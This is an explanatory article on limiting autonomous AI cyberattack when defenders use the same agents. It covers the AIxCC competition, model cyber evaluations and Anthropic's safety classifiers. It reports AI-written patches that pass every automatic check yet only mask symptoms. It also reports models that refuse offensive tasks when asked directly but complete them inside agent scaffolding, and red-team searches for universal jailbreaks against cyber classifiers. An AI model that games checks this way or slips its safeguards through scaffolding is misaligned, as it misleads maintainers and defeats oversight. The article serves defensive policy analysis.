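# Restricting autonomous cyberattack by AI agents that defenders also use

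## How one agent can attack or defend

Restrictions on autonomous cyberattack are the rules, checks and technical barriers that AI companies, governments and security teams use to keep AI agents from breaking into computer systems without permission. They are hard to design because defenders use the same agents. An agent repairing a software flaw first finds the flaw and proves that it is real. Those steps are also most of the work of an attack, so a barrier that blocks them also prevents the repair.

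An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The model alone only produces text. The software around it, called scaffolding, supplies the tools, a memory and a loop to work in. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides that loop into eight stages: taking in the task, retrieving relevant information, reasoning, planning, choosing an action, carrying it out, observing the result and reflecting on it. Simple agents skip some of these stages, and most agents repeat the later ones many times before they finish.

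A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not intend, and a patch is a code change that removes the flaw. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access, control or data. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about or have not yet fixed, which makes it valuable to attackers and urgent to fix.

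### One flaw, followed to the fork

Suppose a photo website relies on a small library to open image files, and the library has a very old kind of flaw. Each image can carry a caption. The programmer set aside memory for 64 characters but wrote a routine that copies as many characters as the file specifies, without checking that they fit. A longer caption would overwrite neighbouring memory, where the program keeps other data it needs.

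An agent given the source code and told to look for memory errors first searches for places where the code copies outside data into a fixed-size space, and finds the caption routine. This is only a suspicion, since an earlier part of the program might reject long captions. The agent reads the code that handles the caption before it reaches the routine, finds no such check, and writes an image file with a caption far longer than 64 characters. It runs the library on the file, and the library crashes. The file is a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers a flaw, typically by crashing the program, without turning it into a working attack.

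Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and keeps the ones that break it, could have found the same crash without any prior suspicion of a bug. The two methods also work well together. Shahriar and colleagues describe a system in which a language model works out the grammar of a network protocol, and a fuzzer uses that grammar to generate messages that reach parts of the program it had been missing.

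The crash alone doesn't reveal its cause, so the agent reads the crash report, returns to the line of code involved, tries captions just under and just over the limit, and concludes that the missing length check is the cause. A maintainer who wants to fix the library and a criminal who wants to break into the photo website both need every one of these steps. At this point, both would have an image that triggers the crash and a paragraph explaining it.

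From this point, the attacker's and defender's agents do different work. The defender's agent writes a patch, in this case a line that rejects captions too long for the space. It then rebuilds the library, opens the crashing image again to confirm that nothing breaks, and runs the existing tests to confirm that ordinary photos still load. These checks matter. Shahriar and colleagues describe an evaluation that accepted a repair only if the original proof failed against it, and it revealed major weaknesses in models that had looked good on shallower measures.

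The attacker's agent leaves the flaw in place. It has to turn a crash into control of the program, which is usually harder than causing the crash and sometimes impossible. Then it or its operator has to pick a victim that runs the library. A published patch can help the attacker too, by showing where the flaw was. Evaluators measure this offensive work separately. ExploitBench, one of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a vulnerability and scores whether it can develop a complete exploit.

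### Why the fork is not enough

If all defenders stopped after patching, the problem would be fairly easy, because a control could permit everything up to the diagnosis, permit patching, and refuse exploits.

A red-team agent attacks a system with its owner's permission in order to test it, and it takes most of the steps an attacker would. It builds the exploit, picks a machine, gets in, and often continues to see how far an intruder could go. One such system, ARTEMIS, ran up to eight coordinated agents on a live enterprise network of about 8,000 machines. Shahriar and colleagues report that it placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten human professionals, and cost roughly $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester. An intruder's agent on that network would have done much the same things.

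The legal and illegal trades in hacking are closely related, and some of their tools are the same. DSIT's *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the British technology ministry, places in a single sector both commercial red teams that do lawful testing and groups that run operations for clients, usually without the target's consent. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents caused by agent frameworks first designed for red teaming, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The framework drawing most attention, Artex, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission the month before. The agency added that these frameworks exploit no new kinds of weakness and give a typical attacker no new capability. They offer speed,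 thoroughness and low cost, and for now they are noisy enough to detect easily. Google has described defenders as having the same tools, which they use on their own systems.

Attack and defence differ in whether the owner has authorised the work, whose system is the target, and what the person running the agent intends to do with the result. None of these is visible in the code, so anyone who wants to tell attack from defence has to look for evidence around it. The exploit for the image library is the same file whether a tester or a thief has it. A script may contain the address of the machine it will contact, but the address does not show whether the owner signed a contract. The purpose can even change after the work is done, if someone steals the tester's exploit or sells it on.

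### Where a control can act

There are seven places to look for that evidence, or to limit the damage when it is missing.

- The request. A safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks or reroutes those it judges dangerous, can let through "fix this caption routine" and stop a demand for a working exploit.
- The user. A trusted access programme gives verified users a model with fewer cyber restrictions, so that a known testing firm gets help that a stranger does not.
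- The output. A company can run the agent itself and send the library's maintainers only the finding and the patch.
- The target. A target allowlist names the systems an agent may touch, and the software around the agent refuses everything else.
- The environment. In a test range, an isolated network of practice systems, an agent can attack without reaching real ones, provided the isolation holds.
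- The action. Action-level monitoring covers an agent's commands, tool calls and network traffic as well as its text, and can interrupt a run that strays from a test copy of the photo website to the real one.
- The weights. A company that keeps a model's parameters on its own servers decides who may use the model and how. With an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can download the parameters and run or alter them.

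A classifier has to infer a user's purpose from the wording of a request, and users can lie. An identity check gives better evidence of who is asking, but a verified tester can still target the wrong machine. An allowlist limits which machines the agent may target, but it depends on whoever wrote the list having the right to include each one.

### What the surveys found

Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers on agents and security. Of 113 systems built for security work, 60 had capabilities that were directly offensive or broadly dual-use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. Research is concentrated on tasks where success is quick to verify. Finding vulnerabilities was covered in 52 papers and exploiting them in 50, but only 13 dealt with what an intruder does after getting in, and three with carrying data out. The defensive papers were mostly about detection (27) and repair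 (19). Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM agents security duality* that the abilities that let an agent identify threats more accurately also make it more destructive in an attack.

The two kinds of agent differ most in how much they may do alone. Shahriar and colleagues graded autonomy from Level 0, where a system only makes recommendations, to Level 3, where it plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

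| | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Number graded | 47 | 35 |
| Fully autonomous (Level 3) | 39 (83.0%) | 5 (14.3%) |
| Below Level 3, counted as keeping human approval | 8 (17.0%) | 30 (85.7%) |

The gap is large but should be interpreted with caution. The systems come from research papers, and many of the offensive ones run in sandboxes, where mistakes do no harm. The comparison also leaves out dual-use systems, which are the hardest to classify. The levels reflect how much authority the designers gave a system, so the same model can be at Level 1 in one product and Level 3 in another.

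Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave two reasons in September 2026 why defenders hold their agents back, which Martin set out in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). First, automated tools do well when success is unambiguous, as it is in an attack, where the exploit either works or does not. Defence often has no such signal. Second, defensive actions affect live systems, where a bad patch can take down the network it was meant to protect, while a failed attack may do the attacker no harm. Chismon concluded that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists mandatory human authorisation for consequential actions as a policy option. So a restriction that adds another approval step mostly burdens defenders, who already have several,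 while an attacker with an unrestricted model skips them all.

The ARTEMIS study bears directly on controls inside the model, because models often refused offensive tasks when a person asked directly but completed them inside the agent framework. The first-attempt success rate of another system, HPTSA, fell by a factor of 13 when its developers removed the scaffolding that coordinated its agents. Shahriar and colleagues infer that offensive power comes from the scaffolding rather than the underlying model. The role of scaffolding is well supported, but the claim that the power does not come from the model looks too strong after the tests of late 2026.

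### How capable current models are

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, the hardest test range it has built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Such a large difference between models is hard to reconcile with the idea that success depends mainly on scaffolding.

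The range was a serious obstacle. It took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike earlier AISI ranges, it had no deliberately weak path. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of model use. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. AISI had reported as recently as April that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network.

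AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure the abilities those safeguards must restrict, not what a member of the public can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes two further limits: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team seems more important, because the NCSC has found attacking agents to be noisy.

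Results on real software and hardware are less lopsided. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that includes the discovery of zero-days. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, where GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any challenge in the top "elite" class. (The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are a rough guide at best.)

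The best recent numbers on defense are counts of repaired vulnerabilities. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October 2026. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that NCSC chief executive Richard Horne cited this figure while arguing that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Horne did not say how many of these fixes involved an agent. There is also no agreed way to compare such a count with a score on a test range, since the experts GAO consulted knew of no widely accepted criteria for assessing either the offensive or the defensive capability of generative AI.

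## What DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge built and measured

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) is the largest competition so far for agents built for defence. The US military research agency DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a federal agency for health research. Each entrant had to build a cyber reasoning system, a fully automatic system that finds vulnerabilities and writes patches for them. Given the photo library's source code, such a system would have to produce a tested patch. The organisers decided which steps along the way earned points, and whether anything beyond the crash did. The competition therefore gives some idea of how far task design can keep an agent to defensive work.

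### The final

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. The final run lasted about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study that competitors and organisers wrote from the competition's records. The rules barred any human intervention. Every team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial language models, and no team used up either.

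The systems worked on 53 challenge projects, which were copies of real open-source programs, most of them with planted flaws. Five had no fuzzing harness, a small program that passes test inputs to one part of the software, and did not count towards the score. The other 48 came from C and Java programs ranging from 16,000 lines of code (libexif, which reads photo metadata) to 4.9 million (Wireshark, which inspects network traffic). Thirty-two of them imitated code review, in which a reviewer decides whether a proposed change breaks anything. The other 16 required a search of the whole program.

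The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old bugs, because published bugs might have been in a language model's training data. They added the flaws only to the competition's copies, never to the public code, as DARPA (2025) had promised when it published the scoring guide. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its winning system, describes the competition environment as isolated, which kept the contest fair, but with access to the AI services that the teams needed.

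### From source code to a submitted patch

The seven systems looked very different inside, but they went through much the same steps.

All seven teams ran many fuzzers in parallel. A fuzzer alters its inputs more or less at random and keeps those that reach new code. This works well until the program requires an input that random changes are unlikely to produce, such as a valid spreadsheet or a correctly compressed block. Six teams therefore had a language model read the code and write Python scripts to generate better starting inputs, rather than write the inputs themselves.

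Five teams also used models to look for flaws directly. An agent typically read the source code, listed suspicious places, discarded the weak candidates and tried to write an input that would trigger the remaining suspected flaws, using a debugger and a record of executed lines as guides. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish split this last step between two agents, one to get the program to the suspect line and one to make it fail there. Failed attempts were still of some use, because a fuzzer could start from an input that had come close.

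To measure what the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing alone on the planted flaws, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each harness. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs must follow stricter formats. Six of the seven competition systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Most of these were in challenges that included a code change, which indicated where to look. Others were reachable only with input that satisfied a condition such as a text pattern or an encoding step, which a model can work out by reading the code but a fuzzer can meet only by chance.

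A crash counted as a proof of vulnerability only if it happened again on a rerun. One planted flaw in systemd, a core component of Linux, crashes the program only on the second run. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, but systems that checked only once threw away valid proofs.

The system next diagnoses the flaw. Four teams used a separate component for this because they considered finding the cause and writing the fix to be different problems. The patching agent then receives the crash report, searches the code for whatever else it needs and writes a change. As in the photo library example, the system rebuilds the program with the patch, reruns the proof and runs the project's own tests, though 42-b3yond-6ug skipped the tests. If a check fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again. Shellphish also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes, in case the fix covered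 only one route to the flaw.

Teams had to choose which patches to submit, because one flaw can cause many crashes. Four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop every crash they knew of. Three teams also wrote patches for flaws they suspected but could not prove, and held these patches back until later in each challenge because they were more likely to be wrong.

### Many methods or one workflow

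Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, included in its system, ATLANTIS, every technique that found or fixed flaws that other techniques could not. ATLANTIS had several independent bug finders that shared promising inputs, and eight patching agents with different designs, some of which were off-the-shelf coding agents. It stopped work on a flaw as soon as any agent produced a patch that passed the checks.

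Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, used its engineers' knowledge of the job to break the work into fixed steps. Its system, Buttercup, used a language model only where conventional tools fell short. Four agents handled a patch in order: one found the cause, one chose a strategy, one wrote the code, and one studied any failure and advised on the next attempt. The firm avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected mid-range ones to do well on small, clearly defined problems.

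The fixed workflow was cheaper. Trail of Bits (2025) put its own spending at $39,600, or $181 per point scored, against $103,300 and $263 for Team Atlanta. It found 28 flaws and patched 19. Team Atlanta won by 392.8 points to 219.4, but that margin is a poor measure of which design is better at analyzing code. Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system, was competitive early on and stalled after the third of seven phases, most likely because of a Wireshark challenge that needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. When the two systems submitted patches, their accuracy was close, at 83.8% for Team Atlanta and 79.2% for Trail of Bits.

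Breakdowns like this decided much of the ranking. Lacrosse, which came last, lost its central scheduler when the machine ran out of memory, and it produced more than 1,200 proofs, all of the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system with only plain fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have reached the top three if it had kept running. The final was therefore largely a test of engineering, and its scores are a weaker measure of the underlying models' limits than a benchmark would be.

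### What the points rewarded

A proof earned 1 to 2 points and a patch 3 to 6. Some challenges came with reports from a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it, and a correct verdict on one of these reports earned 0.5 to 1 point. Teams could also submit a bundle, which links the proof, patch and report that concern the same flaw. A fully correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and a team could lose as many for a wrong one. The points for proofs, patches and verdicts fell over time, reaching half their initial value at the deadline.

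A system that proves a flaw and patches it immediately earns 2 + 6 = 8 points, and a correct bundle can bring the total to 15. A system that only proves the flaw gets 2. A system that earns the 8 points but links the proof to the wrong patch can lose up to 7 of them. The organisers reasoned that each submission should be worth the developer time it saves, and that a wrong link wastes a lot of that time.

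A multiplier then reduced each challenge's total according to the share of submissions that were correct. The reduction was negligible at 90%, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%, which fits the formula 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share correct. Teams could therefore experiment a fair amount with little penalty, but Theori still lost second place because of the multiplier. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points to Trail of Bits' 220, but it finished 8.7 points behind.

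The effect of weighting patches so heavily is easiest to see by putting the winner next to the team that came sixth.

| Points for | Team Atlanta | 42-b3yond-6ug |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| Patches | 171.0 | 14.2 |
| Analyser reports | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| Bundles | 136.2 | 11.0 |
| Final score | 392.8 | 105.0 |

Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug were almost level at proving flaws. Proofs account for only 9.5 points of the 287.8-point gap between them, while patches account for 156.8 and bundles for 125.2. Only four of 42-b3yond-6ug's patches counted, against 37 from Team Atlanta. By its own analysis, 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code, so the gap doesn't show that it couldn't write patches. It lost bundle points too, because bundles mostly pair a proof with a patch. Under these rules, the reason for the missing patches hardly mattered, and a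 system that found flaws about as well as the winner but delivered few patches finished near the bottom.

In the 2024 semifinal, a team could score a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself, which held back systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery. The organisers then changed the rules, and in the final they tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams.

### How many flaws the systems found

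Programme manager Carney announced at the award ceremony that the competing systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%) (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). A year earlier, the semifinal systems had found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024).

A correction to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lowers the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, after a further review by the competition's administrator. The numbers found (54) and patched (43) are unchanged, so the shares rise to 86% and 68%. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, all of them in the 48 scored projects. The other seven may have been in the five unscored projects, but this is a guess. Some coverage still gives the old percentages, including CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability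 discovery*.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and here three different totals are in use. They come from different stages of checking.

- The award-day figure was 18, with 6 in C and 12 in Java. The systems had patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws at about the same time.
- Zhang and colleagues, who had the full competition database, count 25 distinct flaws in 10 projects, with patches for 12.
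- Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives 27. This is the number of candidate issues that Ada Logics, a security firm, managed to reproduce before anyone contacted the maintainers.

A reproducible crash is not always a security problem, and some of the 27 were not. One was a bug that OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, had already found and the project had not fixed. Others fell outside what a project promises to protect against. The developers of Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, tell users to expect any kind of exception when processing a file, so they learn nothing from a report that a strange file causes one. Woeste suggests that cyber reasoning systems should read such statements before reporting bugs. Even 18 may therefore be somewhat too high as a count of working defensive finds.

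DARPA's cost and speed figures need similar care. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, down from two hours at the semifinal. DARPA compared the cost of about $152 per successful task with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a successful task was any submission that scored, including a proof of a vulnerability without a patch or a verdict on an analyser's report. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and produced 19 patches, or a little over $2,000 per repaired flaw, including the proofs. That is still cheap compared with skilled labour, but more than ten times the $152 figure.

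### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues then tested two patching agents on all 63 planted flaws, in much easier conditions than the final. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. The other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's set of eight, which searches the code, writes a patch and repeats. Both received a working proof and a crash report for every flaw, so they did not have to find the flaws. Each could write up to three patches in each of three runs.

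Two experts then checked the patches that had passed the rebuild, the proof and the functional tests. They judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) to be wrong.

Many of these patches treated only the symptom. When a program hung in an endless loop, the agents tended to add a fixed limit on the number of iterations without fixing the cause. Other patches blocked one way of triggering the flaw but not another, or changed what the program does. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but got the colours wrong along the edges of pictures. Another introduced a memory leak. In the photo library, a patch that silently cut every caption to 32 characters would stop the crash and pass any test that used only short captions.

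The best competition systems did better, with 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' patches wrong. Shellphish had no wrong patches, but it submitted only 11. Theori and the team called All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had most of their patches rejected, largely because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. The more accurate systems all did extra checking, by testing a patch against several proofs, fuzzing the repaired program, or having a model criticise the fix. Every system and both ordinary agents failed on seven Java flaws. Four of these were infinite loops, which hang the program and leave little crash information to start from.

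MultiRetrieval ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and current models are far stronger, but the problem has persisted. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a later review in which Team Atlanta researchers read 630 AI-written patches and found that 20–40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Choosing among patches from several agents matched or beat the best single agent, but someone still had to read the patches. This supports the point made by Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defence lacks a clear signal of success. A machine can easily confirm a crash, but whether a repair is right depends on what the owner wants the program to do, and the tests record only part of that.

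### What the design restricted

DARPA's earlier contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, included attack. Automatic systems had to detect, exploit and patch flaws, and teams attacked and defended simplified programs. The programs were made for the contest and ran on DECREE, an operating system specific to it, so an exploit for one of them would have had little use elsewhere.

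AIxCC used real software, which makes the results far more valuable to defenders and potentially to attackers, and it stopped rewarding exploits. Teams could prove a vulnerability with an input that crashed the program. They earned no points for turning the crash into control of the program or for breaking into a machine that ran it. A patch earned up to three times as many points as a proof, so teams had a strong incentive to spend the two years on repair.

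The organisers also controlled the disclosure of real flaws. Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the competition, worked with Ada Logics and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit, to contact maintainers privately. They sent proof of each flaw with advice on a fix, and withheld the details until a fix was out or a standard 90-day period had passed.

These rules applied only during the competition, and the systems themselves carry no such limits. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office in charge, explained in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that teams had to publish their systems as open source to collect their prize money. All seven did so under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which do not let an author forbid particular uses. Companies that sell patching as a service keep the agent on their own machines, but anyone can download ATLANTIS or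 Buttercup and use it to find flaws and prove they exist without running the part that repairs them.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the designs to write exploits automatically. They respond that the systems also repair code, so defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers use them. This is a reasonable bet, the same one behind public fuzzing services, but it succeeds only if maintainers, or people working with them, run the systems and get the patches accepted.

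The companies whose models the systems call kept some control. About 94% of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, either of which can refuse a request or close an account. The finalists depended on these companies because their models worked best in 2025, when only one finalist deployed an open-source model that it had fine-tuned. The released code does not require users to keep using these companies' models.

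### Use since the final

For months after their release, the systems were open but very hard to use. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven in *OSS-CRS* and found them tied to a competition cloud that no longer existed. ATLANTIS alone needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Some teams had published versions or instructions for running their systems on a local machine (Trail of Bits had one for a laptop), but nobody could combine one system's bug finder with another's patcher. For a while, these difficulties probably limited the spread of the tools, among defenders and everyone else, more than any rule did.

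OSS-CRS, the framework Chin and colleagues built, removes most of that inconvenience. It runs a cyber reasoning system on a single computer, caps its spending on language models, and lets several systems exchange inputs, proofs and patches through shared folders. It accepts any of the more than 1,000 projects set up for OSS-Fuzz. Users can connect it to commercial models or models on their own servers. Moving each of ATLANTIS's three main bug finders to OSS-CRS took between one and a little over four days of work.

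The researchers then ran the transplanted bug finders on eight open-source projects, with 16 processor cores, 24 hours and a $50 model budget for each project. The bug finders found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. When the paper was written, maintainers had fixed three of the 10, confirmed another and not yet responded about the other six. The researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it.

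In April 2026 OSS-CRS joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation. The foundation has since set up a special interest group for cyber reasoning systems and also hosts FuzzingBrain, the system that came fourth. Several counts of later finds have appeared:

| Who | Found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, with OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
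| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 of them fixed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 in other software | not given |

These figures come from Woeste, and FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* gives the same numbers for its own system. DARPA also paid the finalists up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 per team to look for flaws in important software. By the end of that programme in March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The counts may overlap, so adding them together could count some flaws twice. The share that maintainers have fixed is more informative than the number found, and for FuzzingBrain it is 58%.

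Maintainers' time is now scarce. The curl project, whose software transfers data for a vast number of other programs, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports swamped its reviewers with unconfirmed findings. The developers of FFmpeg, a video library, criticised Google for sending valid bugs without patches. A cyber reasoning system addresses both complaints better than a tool that only finds bugs, because it sends a proof and usually a fix. But perhaps a fifth or more of the fixes are wrong in ways that only a careful reader will notice, so someone still has to review them. OpenSSF's current approach is to have people check reports and patches before they reach the maintainers.

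## Sorting requests by what they ask for

DARPA steered contestants towards repair by choosing what to reward. A company that sells access to a model can't steer its customers this way, and it doesn't know most of them. It still has to decide which requests the model should answer, and it leaves most of these decisions to a safety classifier that runs alongside the main model.

Anthropic has described the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model in some detail. It released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, and the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, with the cyber safeguards lifted.

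### A second model beside the first

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two-stage check in Fable 5.1, the September version. A probe, a detector that uses the numbers the model computes as it processes text, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then reads those conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. This presumably saves computation, because the probe reuses calculations the main model has already made and the trained language model, which needs more computation, reads only part of the traffic.

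Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, including some altered to look like attempts to bypass the safeguards, and then added attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which it sees as the route to widespread abuse.

A classifier has much more material to examine in an agent's work than in a chat. Claude Opus 5 has the same kind of two-stage check, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that files, memory, search results and connected tools can all trigger it. An agent cleaning up a server could therefore set off the classifier by opening a malicious file that an intruder left, even if the agent's instructions were harmless.

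When the classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic argued at launch that this is far better for the user than a refusal. The same arrangement covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, with the fallback switched off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody in those tests tried to evade them.

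The fallback gives up a lot of capability. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying abilities, but the classifiers fired in every cyber evaluation Anthropic ran, so the company rates Fable 5.1 as nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

### Anthropic's four categories

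After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort cyber requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, moving between machines inside a network | Block until there are better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
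| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw, analysing logs, responding to an incident | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Work on the photo library could fall into any of the four categories. Fixing the caption routine after someone has reported the flaw is benign. Looking for the flaw is low-risk dual use if other models could also find it. Turning the crash into control of the program is high-risk, and using that control to encrypt the website's photos for ransom is prohibited.

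Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of it. For instance, a red team may need to know whether an intruder could evade antivirus software. High-risk work is part of security professionals' daily work, and Anthropic says that only context separates its legitimate uses from harmful ones.

Finding vulnerabilities needed its own rule because so much defensive work depends on it. Anthropic aimed to block only what it calls high-uplift finding, meaning finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. It reasoned that if many models can find a flaw, attackers gain little from another model that can find it, while defenders gain from having the flaw fixed. Anthropic kept automatic exploit generation blocked either way.

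This rule is awkward for defenders because it withholds the flaws they are least able to find by other means. It also looks hard to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and a classifier often has to decide before then. The threshold also changes each time a competitor releases a stronger model.

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set this one to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifier still catches a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is. The margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it includes much of the low-risk category.

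At the launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This average covers all sessions, including those of users who never mention security, and counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Some people have mistaken it for a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, including a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US. The practitioner had seen significantly more blocks than that on legitimate work, often over terms as ordinary as "CVE", the standard label for a published vulnerability. Both observations can be right, because an average over all users is a very weak indication of how often a security team would trigger the classifier.

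### Why most flags fall on harmless users

Even an accurate classifier mostly stops people who mean no harm. Suppose a model handles a million sessions, of which one in a thousand is malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 3% of the benign ones would flag 950 malicious sessions and 29,970 benign ones.

| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
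| Flagged | 950 | 29,970 | 30,920 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 969,030 | 969,080 |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the roughly 31,000 flagged sessions, 950 (about 3%) are malicious. The rest belong to harmless users, because harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1. Flagging every malicious session would raise the malicious share only to 3.2% (1,000 of 30,970), while halving the false alarms would raise it to 6%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

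The classifier in this example flags 3.1% of sessions, which is also "less than 5%". A fallback rate can therefore be low even when nearly every flag is a mistake. This may also be why a company would respond to a flag by switching models instead of closing the account.

The 50 malicious sessions that get through are a reason to check again afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at Anthropic, in which Claude scores how urgently a person should review each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In the invented million sessions, the same overall rates would give 780 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so about 7% of flags would be correct.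 The reported rates were measured against the stronger classifier, so they don't account for any misuse that both it and Claude missed. Still, the check has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

### Fable 5's withdrawal and return

Anthropic did not expect its classifiers to work in every case. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting the model that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none, but the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

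On June 12, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

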